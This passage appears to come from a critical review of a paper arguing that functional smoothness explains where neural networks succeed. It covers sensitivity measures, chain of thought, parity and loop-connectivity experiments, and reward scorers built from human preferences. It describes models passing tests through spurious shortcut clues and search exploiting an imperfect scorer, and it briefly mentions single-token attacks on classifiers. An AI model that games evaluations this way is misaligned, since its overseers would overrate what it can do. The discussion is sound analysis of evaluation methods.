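The ranking is mostly a judgement based on how these fields have developed, so it cannot also serve as a test of the hypothesis. The paper does measure the sensitivity of some dynamical systems by changing one number in an equation and comparing the simulated motion before and after. A damped oscillator and two other regular systems scored about 0.03 to 0.06, while two chaotic systems scored 0.56 and 0.79. Simple models fitted to the motion tended to lose accuracy sooner when sensitivity was higher. Mathiesen-Dreyfus calls the numbers illustrative because the set of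 systems was small.

Physical systems come last in the ranking, which is compatible with premise 2 even though smoothness is supposed to explain success in control. The ranking is based on changes to a written equation, whereas a robot's policy responds to changes in its measurements. Adding a minus sign can turn the equation of a stable pendulum into that of an unstable one, even if the motion described by each equation changes smoothly with the starting position. A robot can also correct its course at every step, while the experiment lets the two simulations run without correction.

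The measure has a more serious problem when applied to ordinary language. Mathiesen-Dreyfus argues that most one-word changes leave the meaning largely intact and that exceptions such as negation are rare. But the definition uses the largest change rather than the typical one, and almost any sentence has a one-word edit that reverses its meaning, such as adding "not". An average over all edits would fit the argument better.

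The paper also acknowledges that we have no reliable measure of distance between meanings. A standard program for comparing sentences rated mathematical text as smoother than ordinary prose because it treated a change from 5 to 7 as tiny, even though that change can make a calculation wrong. Until someone builds a better measure, nobody can test the ranking of language against mathematics or code.

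Mathiesen-Dreyfus also conjectures that a chain of thought works by replacing one rough function with several smoother ones. The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that the steps can compound differences between inputs. If each of ten steps can double a difference, the whole chain can multiply it by 1,024, which may be worse than answering directly. Running parities avoid this because a changed value only reverses the next one, so the difference never grows. The conjecture therefore fits parity, but it still needs a condition for identifying in advance which problems divide this well.

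### Problems without the usual clues

A model can also appear to reason by relying on clues that happen to correlate with the right answer. Abbe and colleagues gave a transformer a list of links between points and asked whether one point could be reached from another. On random lists of 24 links, it was soon right more than 80% of the time. But further tests suggested that it was using clues such as how many links each point had.

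They then designed a version without these clues. The links form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and every point has the same number of links. If the smaller loops have n links each, any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the model has to combine at least n links to learn anything about the answer. A transformer with ten million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7, and the task also became rapidly harder for larger transformers as n grew.

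Smoothness has little to do with this failure, because the model could pass the first test without learning the rule. Similar clues in ordinary test questions could make a model seem more capable than it is. But these transformers were small and learned the task from scratch, so their failures are weak evidence of what large models can do today.

As a different test, Mathiesen-Dreyfus cites a 2018 study in which researchers changed single tokens to mislead text classifiers. The researchers succeeded far more often when the classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another than when they had to decide whether a text is positive or negative. This fits the idea that logical tasks depend more on individual words, although the classifiers are much older than current language models.

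Large models can do difficult symbolic work. Papazov and colleagues checked proofs that GPT-6 Astra wrote about arithmetic controllers, and these proofs are enough to refute the claim that neural networks cannot do symbolic tasks. They do not test Chollet's narrower claim that ordinary training rarely produces exact programs, because a large model may have read similar proofs, practised on problems with checkable answers, and tried several approaches before finding one that worked. It may also have used software tools.

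We cannot separate these causes by looking only at the finished proof. The parity experiments are much more limited, but they let researchers change one cause at a time. Kim and Suzuki compared a network that received intermediate results with one that did not, and Tsilivis and colleagues compared the same model before and after training with rewards. To find out whether smoothness contributes to a large model's success, researchers would need to vary the strength of its bias toward smooth functions while keeping its data, training and search the same.

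### Tasks without a checker

Open-ended tasks often have no reliable checker. A test of the program that tidies holiday photographs can confirm that no file has disappeared, but not whether two nearly identical pictures count as duplicates. Formal proofs can have the same problem, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

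One alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, train another network to predict their choices, and use its predictions as rewards. Mathiesen-Dreyfus credits this method with making language models better at following instructions, where "summarise this article" and "don't summarise this article" differ by one word but require opposite responses.

An imperfect scorer limits what search can achieve. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are good, and the scorer accepts all of those and 1% of the bad ones. About half of the accepted answers will then be bad. Generating more answers makes it easier to find one that the scorer accepts, but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be good.

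The scorer also has to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. It can do this well if similar answers deserve similar scores and it has learned which answers are similar. But when one misplaced "not" ruins a good answer, a scorer whose output changes slowly with the wording will tend to miss the mistake.
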